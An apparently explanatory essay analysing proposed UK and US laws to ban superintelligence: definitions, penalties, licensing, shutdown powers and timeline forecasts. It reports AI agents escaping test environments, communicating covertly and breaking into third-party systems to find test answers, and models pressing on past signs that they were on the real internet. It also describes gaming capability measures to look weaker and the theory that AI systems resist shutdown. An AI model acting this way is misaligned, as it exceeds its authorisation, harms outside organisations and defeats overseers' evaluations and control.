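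perplexity = (1 / (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ))^(1/*n*)

where each *p* is the probability that the model gave to the correct word. With three words and probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the product is 1/64, so the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is also 4. (Real models work with tokens rather than whole words.) A lower number means better prediction.

The measure is attractive because it gives one number for every model, and that number usually falls smoothly as developers use more computing power and data, so a company can forecast it before training ends. But the measure has no natural cutoff between human and superhuman ability. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues found in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-Token Prediction* (2022) that even fairly small models predicted text better than people did. Whoever sets the limit would have to choose it on other grounds.

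On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also argued that a perplexity limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks. A company that had reached the limit could use this training to make its model better at hacking or research without making it better at predicting text.

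A company could game this measure by making its model look worse than it is, whereas companies that cheat on ordinary tests make their models look better. Suppose a model gives the correct word a probability of 90%, so that its perplexity on that word is about 1.1. If the developer adjusts the model to give the same word 50% and spread the rest over hundreds of others, the perplexity rises to 2, although the model still ranks that word first and is about as useful as before. An inspector with full access to the model could probably detect such a crude trick, but perhaps not a cleverer one. Kaplan works for a competitor of OpenAI's and has an interest in which measure the industry adopts, but that doesn't make this weakness any less real.

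### One model under five definitions

GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, shows how much the definitions can differ. In every run it completed, the model took over a simulated company network without human help, according to *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026) by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. The conditions favoured the model, because its safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave it extra access at the start. The table assumes that OpenAI had built the model where the relevant law applied.

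| Definition | Does it cover GPT-6.2 Astra? | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome (UK clause 3) | Probably not | Whether beating an undefended test network shows an ability to overcome the state's authorities |
| Comparison with people (US bill) | Unclear | Which people and which tasks an evaluator chooses |
| Precursors (UK draft) | It has a listed skill | Whether its developers materially improved that skill |
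| Precursors (US bill) | Very probably | Whether it displays any one of six characteristics |
| Training compute (US pause and S. 2938) | Very probably, under both lines | The number of operations, which OpenAI knows |
| Perplexity | No answer yet | A limit that nobody has set |

The institute's test is good evidence on precursors because it measured almost exactly the ability the UK draft describes, breaking into a network independently. An earlier OpenAI model had never succeeded at it, so an expert could easily call the improvement material. However, the test is weak evidence under clause 3 because a real government has people who notice an attack and respond, and the simulated company had none.

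Astra's hacking ability is little evidence that it meets a definition based on comparison with people, because hacking is only one of many cognitive tasks. Astra might hack better than most professionals and still do worse than humans at most of the tasks the evaluator listed. Compute thresholds give the most definite answer, but they don't measure hacking ability, so a weather model trained with the same amount of compute would get the same answer.

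Much of this evidence also depends on whether companies look for dangerous abilities and report what they find. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out "critical" hacking ability in one of its models. *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that the company then dismantled the team responsible for judging whether models reach that level. Bilge works for ControlAI and is not a neutral source, but if the report is right, a law could not safely rely on companies' own assessments and would need testers like the institute's.

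### Models already in use

Schlangen's main argument in Reason is that the US bill would outlaw the AI that frontier companies are building today. The bill lists six precursor characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence, and it would forbid anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays even one of them. Schlangen points out that the bill's sponsors attributed two of the six to current models. In the press release that introduced the bill, they wrote that these models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI".

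Evidence from the companies supports this reading. *AI is now building its own successor* (Barrett, 2026) describes disclosures from leading laboratories in September 2026 that AI is increasingly building the next version of itself. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, and that most of the acceleration came from using AI in research. Whether that counts as "greatly" accelerating research is debatable, but Schlangen points out that the bill also covers systems that "automate" research, without that qualifier.

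Supporters could consistently answer that the bill is meant to stop these models, since its sponsors think the companies have already gone too far, but Casar presented it differently. According to Roll Call, he told reporters that it would not pause all AI systems and spoke warmly of the medical breakthroughs AI might bring. A voter would reasonably conclude that the permanent ban applied to future superintelligence and that today's best models faced a temporary pause at most. If Schlangen has read the text correctly, the permanent ban would cover some of those models, and Congress should either say so openly or narrow the list.

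Casar has since called for a "skinny bill" that covers only recursive self-improvement. It would need to define that term, which the current bill uses once without explanation. Drafters could start from the UK draft's description of automated research, if they close the loophole for managers who approve plans without reading them.

### Relying on expert judgement

*What could a policy banning AGI look like?* (tsvibt, 2024) lists the difficulty of defining AGI among the problems with a ban, but asks which of those problems are dealbreakers. Supporters of a ban can fairly say that the definition problem is not a dealbreaker, because the law already relies on judgement in serious cases. British drivers can go to prison for driving that "falls far below what would be expected of a competent and careful driver". Juries reach verdicts under this standard even though Parliament did not list every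 dangerous manoeuvre. Medicines regulators also use judgement to decide whether a drug is safe enough, because no single number settles the matter.

ControlAI's draft uses the same approach for precursor skills. Under clause 13, an improvement is "material" if a person with relevant expertise, using the evidence reasonably available at the time, would consider it a meaningful increase in the system's ability. The limit on evidence protects developers from blame for what experts discovered only later. The drafters should extend this definition to clause 7. They wrote it "for the purposes of this section", but the main offence in clause 7 also depends on material improvements and doesn't define them. A court would probably borrow the definition in clause 13, but people who face life imprisonment should know in advance which definition applies.

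The comparison with driving has limits. Most jurors have spent years on the road, and people broadly agree on what careful drivers do. AI evaluation is a young field in which qualified people disagree about what a test result means, so the prosecution and the defence could each find an expert to support them. Hernandez argues in *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome* that courts can tolerate some vagueness in ordinary crimes because a wrong verdict does not endanger civilisation, whereas a mistake about superintelligence might.

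Clause 13 is meant to make expert judgement more predictable. Ministers could set test methods and numerical thresholds that count as evidence, though not conclusive evidence, of a material improvement. A company could plan around a threshold, but it could not be certain that staying below it was enough. Ministers would also have to explain to Parliament which dangers their rules address and review that explanation at least every six months. Frequent reviews would help the law keep up with research, but a company might begin a long training run under one set of rules and finish it under another.

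## Bans, pauses, licences and shutdown powers: how the proposed laws would work

Even a law with clear definitions works only if officials can find out what a company is building and order it to stop. Current laws mostly require companies to disclose what they are doing. Where officials can intervene, they can usually block a model's release but not its training. The British and American bills of September 2026 would change that in very different ways.

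### What existing law can stop

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and follow it. All covered developers must report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. But the state cannot block a release, so a company can release a risky model if its own framework permits it. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, is similar, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations.

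The European Union has more power. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale in Europe and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. However, the act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, and OpenAI's agents escaped during this kind of testing. The act may therefore not cover a system that a company keeps inside its own laboratory.

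In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that gives the federal government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. In the same month, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. Lawfare has described the result as licensing in practice.

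Britain has no law specifically for frontier models. A minister told Parliament in May 2026 that existing regulations apply to AI "at the point of use", according to Westminster Brief. For example, a bank that uses AI to reject loan applicants must obey equality law, but a company that has trained a model and not yet sold it has no comparable duty. *UK needs regulation to tackle superintelligent AI, researchers, lawmakers say* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that speakers at an event in Parliament on 7 September called for licensing of advanced AI and for a law to make the AI Security Institute permanent.

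### Offences and penalties in the UK bill

Sobel introduced his bill the next day. It appears to be very close to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*, which dates from May 2026 and credits a parliamentary lawyer, Daniel Greenberg, with helping to write it. The bill's definition of superintelligence, as quoted in Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, differs from the draft's only in using "capability" instead of "capabilities". The bill would prohibit "the development, deployment and operation" of superintelligence, as quoted in Stan (2026), *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, and the draft uses the same words. Some offences or powers may have changed, so the clause numbers and details below are from the May draft.

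Clause 7 creates two main offences. The first is intentionally doing something designed to develop superintelligence or to "facilitate" its development. The second is acting with reckless disregard for the risk of doing either. Facilitating includes work designed to materially improve one of the precursor skills. An engineer who deliberately trained a model to break into networks more effectively could therefore face life imprisonment, even if nobody had built a superintelligence or meant to. Someone charged with the intentional offence cannot plead that the work was meant to be beneficial or that it followed a voluntary safety code. Clause 9 makes it an offence to deploy or operate a superintelligence. Clause 14 forbids work on automated AI research, with the same penalties as clause 7.

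A skill counts as a precursor only once the Home Secretary has listed it in regulations. The draft requires the Home Secretary to list all four skills but sets no deadline, so a government that disliked the law could keep a large part of it from taking effect until someone challenged the delay in court.

A court could fine a company convicted under clause 7 up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. If the offence continued, the court could add a daily fine of up to 5% of the company's average daily turnover. For a company with a turnover of £20 billion a year, the first fine could reach £2 billion and the daily fine about £2.7 million. At that rate, the daily fines would take two years to add up to the first fine.

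The formula produces much smaller fines for a laboratory that has wealthy investors but no sales. Its maximum fine would be £18 million, and its daily fine would be zero. The forfeiture rules would be a greater threat to it. After a conviction, the court must confiscate the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), code, data and hardware involved in the offence, and have them destroyed unless investigators need them. The draft makes no exception for rented chips.

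Individuals are also liable for what their company does. Clause 22 treats a person as having committed a company's offence if they were partly responsible for it or took part in work that contributed to it. An employee's only defence is to show that they did not intend to take part in anything illegal, could not reasonably have known they were doing so, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. The maximum sentence is the same for a junior engineer as for a chief executive, but judges must take seniority into account, so the engineer would probably get a much shorter one.

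### Should recklessness be a crime?

Clause 8 defines recklessness. The work must have carried a substantial risk of developing superintelligence or facilitating its development. The developer must also have failed to consider that risk properly, or gone ahead despite it, when a reasonable person with the same knowledge, expertise and resources would not have.

Two presumptions make this easier to prove. If the work is connected with a material improvement in a precursor skill, the court presumes there was a substantial risk. If the developer also failed to take a precaution that ministers require, and the failure was connected with the risk, that establishes recklessness unless there is evidence to the contrary.

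Suppose a company trains a model to write better software and discovers that it has also become much better at hacking. That discovery would create a presumption of substantial risk. If someone had also skipped a required step in filtering the training data, the prosecution would have most of what it needed to prove its case, even though nobody at the company intended to improve the model's hacking. The company could argue that the result was unforeseeable or that it had taken extra precautions. But the court would credit only precautions designed to avoid creating a superintelligence, not those designed to contain one.

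One objection is that people could go to prison for life without meaning any harm, in a field where new abilities often surprise the people who produce them. Clause 8 is also stricter than the usual English approach. In *R v G* (2003), a case about two boys who set fire to a shop's bins, the House of Lords held that a person is reckless about damaging property only if they are aware of the risk. Under clause 8, a court could convict a developer who never thought about the risk. Some careful researchers might leave Britain as a result, and those who stayed would not necessarily be more cautious.

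Supporters can reply that an offence that required intent would apply to almost nobody, because the draft defines superintelligence by its ability to overcome the army, the government and the police, and no company will admit to wanting that. British courts can already impose life imprisonment for gross negligence manslaughter, which does not require intent to hurt anyone. Unlike clause 7, that offence requires a victim, but if the campaigners are right about the danger, a law that applied only after someone was harmed would be useless.

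This is a good reason to have a recklessness offence, but it doesn't show that the offence needs the same maximum sentence as an intentional one, or that it should cover people who were unaware of the risk. Parliament could limit the offence to developers who knew of the risk and still cover the people ControlAI worries about most. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed the 2023 extinction statement, so they would struggle to convince a jury that they were unaware of the risk.

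### How British officials would find and stop a project

Training a frontier model takes an enormous number of specialised chips, so monitoring the owners of those chips is a good way to detect it. Under clause 12, the Home Secretary would designate the main suppliers of AI computing power in Britain. Each would send regular returns to the Home Office and keep a register of its customers, recording how much computing power they got and, as far as the supplier knew, what it was for. Any supplier, designated or not, would have to report a customer it suspected of breaking the law, much as banks report suspected money laundering.

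This is monitoring rather than licensing, because a customer would not need permission to train a model. The supplier would not have to verify the customer's stated plans. An unusually large order would give officials a reason to ask questions, but a customer that split its order among several suppliers might go unnoticed until someone compared the suppliers' registers.

Clause 13 would also oblige ministers to make AI developers take precautions, including filtering out training material likely to improve a precursor skill and not rewarding a model for using one. The burden must be proportionate to the risk, so a company that makes a chatbot for booking appointments should have little to do. A developer that ignores the precautions without a reasonable excuse commits an offence under clause 13(9). However, clause 20 mistakenly sets the fine for breaches of clause 13(7), which is about ministers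 reviewing their own reasoning. Parliament could correct the reference by changing one digit, but as written, the offence that ordinary developers are most likely to commit has no penalty.

Inspectors could visit regulated companies without suspecting them of anything, and could visit other companies if the Home Secretary had reasonable grounds to suspect a serious offence. The draft does not require a warrant for business premises. Inspectors could run and test an AI system themselves and forbid the company to watch the tests or keep the results, presumably to stop companies from training their models to pass. The company could not then easily check the inspectors' work, even though a mistaken result might lead the Home Secretary to shut down its project.

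The Home Secretary could do that in two ways. ControlAI's draft allows suspension notices when a company has broken the law or is likely to, and when carrying on would create a material risk of contributing to superintelligence. A notice can order the company to stop an activity or switch off systems. An emergency direction can order the same of a company that has broken no rule, if one of its systems has reached or is approaching a level of a precursor skill that puts national security at risk. A minister would probably rely on evidence like the result of the AI Security Institute's test of GPT-6.2 Astra.

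An emergency direction can last for at most six months. For each renewal, the Home Secretary must review the evidence, give Parliament reasons, and consider whether something less restrictive would be enough. Suspension notices have none of these safeguards. Each notice must state how long it lasts, but the draft sets no maximum. Disobeying a notice or a direction carries up to two years in prison. The draft provides no appeal to a tribunal. A company could seek judicial review, but judges usually ask whether the minister acted lawfully and rationally, not whether the minister was right about the model.

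Severe penalties also give people a reason to hide accidents. The draft tries to counter this with a self-reporting scheme for developers who get an unintended result after taking the prescribed measures. People who report someone else's offence before they are under investigation would face reduced liability, an approach that competition authorities use to break up cartels. A separate whistle-blowing scheme would offer anonymous channels and immunity to people who acted in good faith and tried to prevent the breach, and make retaliation against them a crime.

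Ministers would have six months after the bill became law to set up both schemes, but the offences would take effect after three. For up to three months, an engineer who discovered a dangerous accident would have to decide whether to report it without knowing what protection they would get. Parliament could avoid this by delaying the offences until the schemes were running.

Unlike the notices and directions, the ban does not expire. The draft contains no test that a developer could pass to be allowed to build superintelligence, so a later Parliament would have to repeal or amend the law to permit it.

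### The US bill

The Sanders–Casar bill would permanently ban superintelligence. It would also impose an immediate pause covering models trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, which would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, Stan reports, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a licence, called a charter, from the department.

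A company would also have to submit its plans to the department before development and get final approval before releasing the system to the public, according to Roll Call. A board of scientific and technical experts would advise the department. A system could escape before release, so final approval alone would not guard against loss of control, and the other controls would matter a great deal. According to Sanders and Casar's summary of 3 September, the agency would monitor frontier systems at every stage and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as getting around shutdown commands.

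The pause would end on an administrative trigger, without anyone having to show that AI was safe, so it could end much too early or much too late. Congress could extend it indefinitely, without voting to do so, by refusing to fund the department and leaving it understaffed. A president who wanted faster development could appoint a like-minded secretary to issue a few undemanding rules and declare the department ready. Even with goodwill on all sides, hiring would be slow because the department would compete with AI companies for the few people who know how to evaluate frontier models.

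Violators could face up to 20 years in prison "in some cases", according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). The sponsors' summary compares this to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. It also proposes a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk describes as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve and permanently stop doing business. This would threaten an unprofitable laboratory far more than the UK draft's turnover-based fine. The threat might be less credible against a company with hundreds of millions of customers, because a government would hesitate to close services that so many people relied on.

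Sanders's Senate office presents the bill as a way to hold companies to their own promises. In 2025 Meta said it would "stop development", and OpenAI said it would "halt further development", if their systems became too dangerous to operate without adequate safeguards. Anthropic made a similar commitment in 2023. But each company kept the right to decide when its systems had become too dangerous. The bill would give that decision to a federal department, which goes further than enforcing the promises as the companies made them.

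### Narrower designs

Some people who fear superintelligence don't support all of these measures. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors but told Roll Call that "a more measured approach is necessary". Several other proposals would restrict less, or restrict something easier to detect. The table shows who would control each limit and how it could end.

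| Proposal | What it would stop | Who decides | On what evidence | How the limit ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute's conditional prohibition | Developing superintelligence | Not specified | Scientific consensus on safety, and public support | Both conditions are met |
| UK kill switch amendment | Running data centres | A minister | An AI security or operational emergency | Presumably when the emergency is over |
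| Data centre moratorium (S. 4214) | Building or upgrading AI data centres | Congress | New laws on AI safety, workers and data centres | One of those laws expressly ends it |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill (S. 2938) | Deploying advanced AI without federal testing | The Energy Department | Information and access from the developer | The developer complies |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Breaches of transparency and audit rules | Private auditors, attorneys general and courts | Incident reports and audits | The company complies |

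A legislature that wanted to turn the Future of Life Institute's two conditions into law would have to decide who judges scientific consensus and public support. It might require three quarters of an appointed scientific panel to agree that a design was controllable, but then the choice of members could matter as much as the evidence. Opinion polls would be an unreliable test of public support, and easier to manipulate than a vote in the legislature, because whoever chose the options in the question could determine the answer.

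A conditional prohibition enforced by a panel closely resembles a very strict licensing system. But a licence covers one company's system, whereas lifting a prohibition frees every company, including those that did nothing to prove their systems safe. A legislature that adopted the institute's conditions would therefore probably also want a licensing system in place when the ban ended.

Clause 14 of ControlAI's draft British bill is fairly close to Casar's idea of a short bill against recursive self-improvement. Prosecutors using that clause would have to prove that someone had intentionally worked on automated AI research, but not that superintelligence was near. A court would decide after the event, mainly from records of who had approved each stage of the research. The ban would last until the legislature repealed it. An American law on this model would not need a new department. It would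 affect leading laboratories immediately, since they already use AI to build its successors, but they could still build superintelligence more slowly with people directing each stage.

#### Shutting down data centres

ControlAI and Sobel, with the support of more than ten MPs, proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let a minister order UK data centres to shut down in an emergency, as a last resort. The UK draft's emergency directions are more precise because a minister can aim them at one developer's system, whereas shutting down a whole data centre might also cut off a hospital or bank that rented space in it. But the data centre's operator could shut it down even if the developer refused to cooperate or had lost control of the system.

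A shutdown power is useful only while the minister knows where the system is running. Campaigners believe a superintelligence would copy itself, and in that case the minister would have to act before it spread to computers nobody had thought to switch off. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover that its agents had escaped. The power therefore depends on monitoring, which the amendment alone would not provide. The evidence in the first hours of an emergency would also be poor, so a sensible law would let the minister act quickly but require an independent review within days. The same would be true of an American law such as the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917.

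#### Stopping new data centres

Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in the U.S. Senate in March. It would stop companies from building or upgrading data centres used to develop or run AI models "at scale". It would also cover any data centre above 20 megawatts that has liquid cooling or can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack of servers, two features common in AI facilities. The largest new AI sites draw around a gigawatt, about 50 times the 20-megawatt threshold.

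Buildings are much easier to find than dangerous abilities. The energy secretary could inspect them, subpoena records and make future permits conditional on compliance. But companies could keep training models on the chips they already have, so the moratorium would slow the growth of computing power without stopping any particular project. It might also push companies to train more capable models on the same chips.

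The bill sets very demanding conditions for ending its moratorium. Congress would have to pass laws ensuring that the federal government approves AI products before release and that workers share in the economic gains. New data centres must not raise electricity bills or "harm the environment". If a court read that last condition literally, few buildings of any kind could meet it. One of the laws would also have to expressly end the moratorium.

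In practice, the conditions would bind only the companies. One Congress cannot bind a later one, so a future majority could repeal the moratorium without meeting any of the conditions. The conditions would still make repeal more awkward politically, because opponents of repeal could point to those that had not been met.

#### Testing and audits

The U.S. Senate bill by Hawley and Blumenthal, S. 2938, would bar anyone from deploying an advanced AI system commercially without taking part in a federal testing programme, but it would not ban any kind of AI outright. The Energy Department would have 90 days to set up the programme. Violators would be fined at least $1 million a day, whereas most fines in these bills are maximums. Even so, $1 million a day is small for the biggest companies. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in about $55 million a day, so an executive might decide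 that releasing a model a month early was worth a $30 million fine, unless the courts set a much higher figure.

A discussion draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, relies more on private auditors. The *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Obernolte's House office describes duties similar to SB 53's for developers with more than $500 million in revenue. These developers would have to publish a framework for catastrophic risks and report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone was in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day, and attorneys general could ask a court for an injunction.

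Each large developer would have to hire an auditor licensed by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, to check whether it was following its framework and whether the framework was good enough. The developers themselves would not need a licence. Having developers pay their own auditors creates a conflict of interest, since an auditor that keeps finding problems may lose its client. The Center could revoke the licence of an auditor that failed to stay independent. However, auditors would be immune from claims for losses caused by a model they had approved, so they would have less to lose from being too lenient.

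Obernolte's draft would also override for three years state laws that specifically target AI model development. That would probably suspend much of SB 53 and the RAISE Act, including their reporting duties, but the federal versions would apply nationwide.

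## The argument that the danger justifies a legal limit

Prison sentences and forced closures need a strong justification, and supporters of the British and American bills offer roughly the same one. Sobel gives a short version in PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, where he calls the summer's hacking incident "an early warning shot" and adds that "we may not get many more". Set out in full, the argument has five premises:

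1. Companies are likely to build AI more capable than people soon.
2. No one can yet reliably control such systems.
3. A failure of control could be catastrophic and irreversible.
4. Companies will not stop by themselves.
5. A law made after the harm would come too late.

Therefore the law should forbid such systems until someone shows that people can control them.

The argument needs all five premises to be true, which makes it weaker than it seems. Someone who thinks each premise has an 80% chance of being true, independently of the others, should put the chance that all five are true at only about 33%. Supporters can reply that a one-in-three chance of being right about a catastrophe is more than enough reason to act, so the argument also depends on how much certainty is needed to justify such a law.

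### How soon companies could build it

METR measures progress by "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate. A task's length is the time a skilled person would need to do it. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the horizon on METR's largely software-based tasks now doubles about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. A working year is about 2,000 hours, which is 74 times as long, or 6.2 doublings. If the trend continued, models would reach a one-year horizon in about 22 months, in the autumn of 2028.

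The trend holds up under some outside checks. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty about how long people take over the tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but at the current pace that would move the 2028 date by only about four months. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that models progressed much more easily from three-minute tasks to 30-minute ones than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the early progress was therefore less impressive than it looked on METR's chart.

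A better objection is that METR mostly tests work whose results a computer can check. METR also tried tasks that need judgement, and the models did badly. The models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's researchers found useful, and were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Epoch AI likewise found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where companies can easily train a model by rewarding correct answers.

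Data from inside the companies support the same conclusion. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with those that OpenAI and Google measured on their own work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. If the gap stayed at a factor of 33, horizons on real work would reach the current extrapolated level after about five doublings, or 18 months. But Naam found that between June and October, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolated one, so the delay could be far longer.

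Forecasters who expect superintelligence soon reply that AI only has to speed up AI research, not be good at everything first. They rely heavily on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the source of the estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the plausible range was 1.3 to 3 times, and METR found no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so lawmakers cannot check the most important estimate in this debate. METR itself thought that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

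METR's report had a large effect anyway. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote that it expected powerful AI only slightly sooner than before (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). Even Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, gave only a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would exist before 2029. The group uses this term for AI so good at research that a company would rather have it than a team of the world's best human researchers. In November, after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all thought such AI would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

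A forecast that moves this far in three months is sensitive to new evidence, but it may also be fragile. In August, even the group's most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance to the acceleration they inferred from METR's report. Other forecasters expect a longer wait. In a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029, and his median date for full automation was 2040. A legislator who agreed with Erdil would still have reason to prepare a law this decade, but much less reason to stop the training runs of 2027.

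### Whether anyone can control it

The best evidence for the second premise comes from the companies. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents based mainly on an unreleased research model found unauthorised ways to communicate with one another and reach the internet. An internal team noticed some of this in late May. In early July, managers dealt with a related outage but did not understand its significance, and staff repaired the system and resumed testing. Within days, the agents regained access and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for answers to a hacking test. OpenAI's monitoring issued an alert on 19 July, more than seven weeks after the team first noticed the behaviour.

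The agents' persistence is the most worrying detail. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on their improvised message board. Most of the agents already had the answer they needed, but they kept going for days because they wrongly believed the scoring software would also check how they had found it. One agent's written reasoning described the attack as "arguably unauthorized", but the agents continued, sometimes because another agent had urged them on.

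OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review more than 141,000 records of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reports that three Claude models each gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. According to Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026), Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with its testing partner had left the connection open. Anthropic found no evidence of lasting harm. It later reported a fourth case, and Meta disclosed an incident of its own, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026).

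In *「超知能」近づく？*, an article for MIT Technology Review's Japanese edition, the prominent AI industry critics Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender argue that poor security caused the break-ins and that talk of "rogue models" lets companies shift the blame to their products. Much of this is right. Anthropic left a connection open, and OpenAI deliberately ran its tests with fewer safeguards than its public products have. A Hugging Face employee who helped investigate concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026).

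But the argument for a ban requires only that AI systems do harmful things their developers did not intend and fail to stop when they should, with or without malice. The models in this incident did both. OpenAI accepts that bad security and bad behaviour can both be to blame. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, it says it first saw the break-in mainly as a security problem and later concluded that the models had resorted to "misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks".

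A more hopeful objection is that newer models behave better. CyberScoop reports that the oldest of the three Claude models identified its target as real and carried on, while the newest stopped. Anthropic then tested two later models in a simulation of one incident. They took harmful actions much less often than their predecessor, though still "at concerning rates", and only after stating that their environment was simulated. This offers little reassurance because models cannot reliably tell a simulation from the real world. In the original incident, the model found signs that it was on the open internet but dismissed them, taking a system date in 2026 as proof that it was still in a simulation.

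Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) added milder cases in October, such as a model that submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. The company judged that these cases had minimal real-world impact. Together the disclosures show that leading companies do not reliably control their current models, but they cannot establish that nobody could control a more capable one, which might be easier to align as well as harder to contain. According to Sobel, Geoffrey Irving, until recently chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, thinks the best plan is not to build superintelligence yet.

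### From lost control to catastrophe

Nobody has observed an irreversible AI catastrophe, so the third premise rests mostly on reasoning. The usual argument, which the computer scientist Steve Omohundro set out in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), is that almost any goal is easier for a system to achieve with more resources and harder once it has been switched off. A capable system with a badly chosen goal would therefore tend to gather resources and resist shutdown, even if nobody had designed it to. If it were also more capable than the people trying to stop it, it would probably succeed, and nobody could then correct the mistake.

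The OpenAI incident is some evidence for the first half of this argument. Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and information that might be useful to the group, much as Omohundro would have predicted. The incident does not support the second half. The agents got in one another's way, and OpenAI shut down the tests and locked away the model. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that observers consider this the first real loss-of-control scenario, but that the immediate consequences were limited. A similar failure in a hospital or power grid could have been much worse, as Booth points out, but people would still have survived to repair the damage.

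Several researchers doubt that the rest of the argument follows. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, has long argued that intelligence doesn't bring a wish to dominate and that engineers can build safe objectives into AI systems. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that a system's abilities are different from its power. In their view, a system has only the power that people and institutions give it, so they can limit its permissions, monitor it and install automatic cut-offs, as they do with other dangerous machinery.

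LeCun's point does not fully answer Omohundro's argument, which doesn't require a system to want to dominate, only to have a goal that more resources would serve. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is harder to answer. Campaigners can say that OpenAI's agents obtained permissions that nobody had given them, even though the company had strong reasons to prevent it. But ordinary security practice might have prevented the break-in, and companies may get better at it. The disagreement is about whether defences would improve as quickly as the systems they have to contain. Past incidents can't settle that, and experts' estimates of extinction risk vary widely, as one would expect when a question depends so heavily on argument.

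### The companies' promises to stop

A law would add little if companies could be trusted to halt in time, as several have promised to do. Senator Bernie Sanders cites promises by Meta and OpenAI in support of the US bill, and his office also quotes Anthropic's 2023 promise to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its technology outpaced its safeguards. At an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Google, promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below limits they would set themselves.

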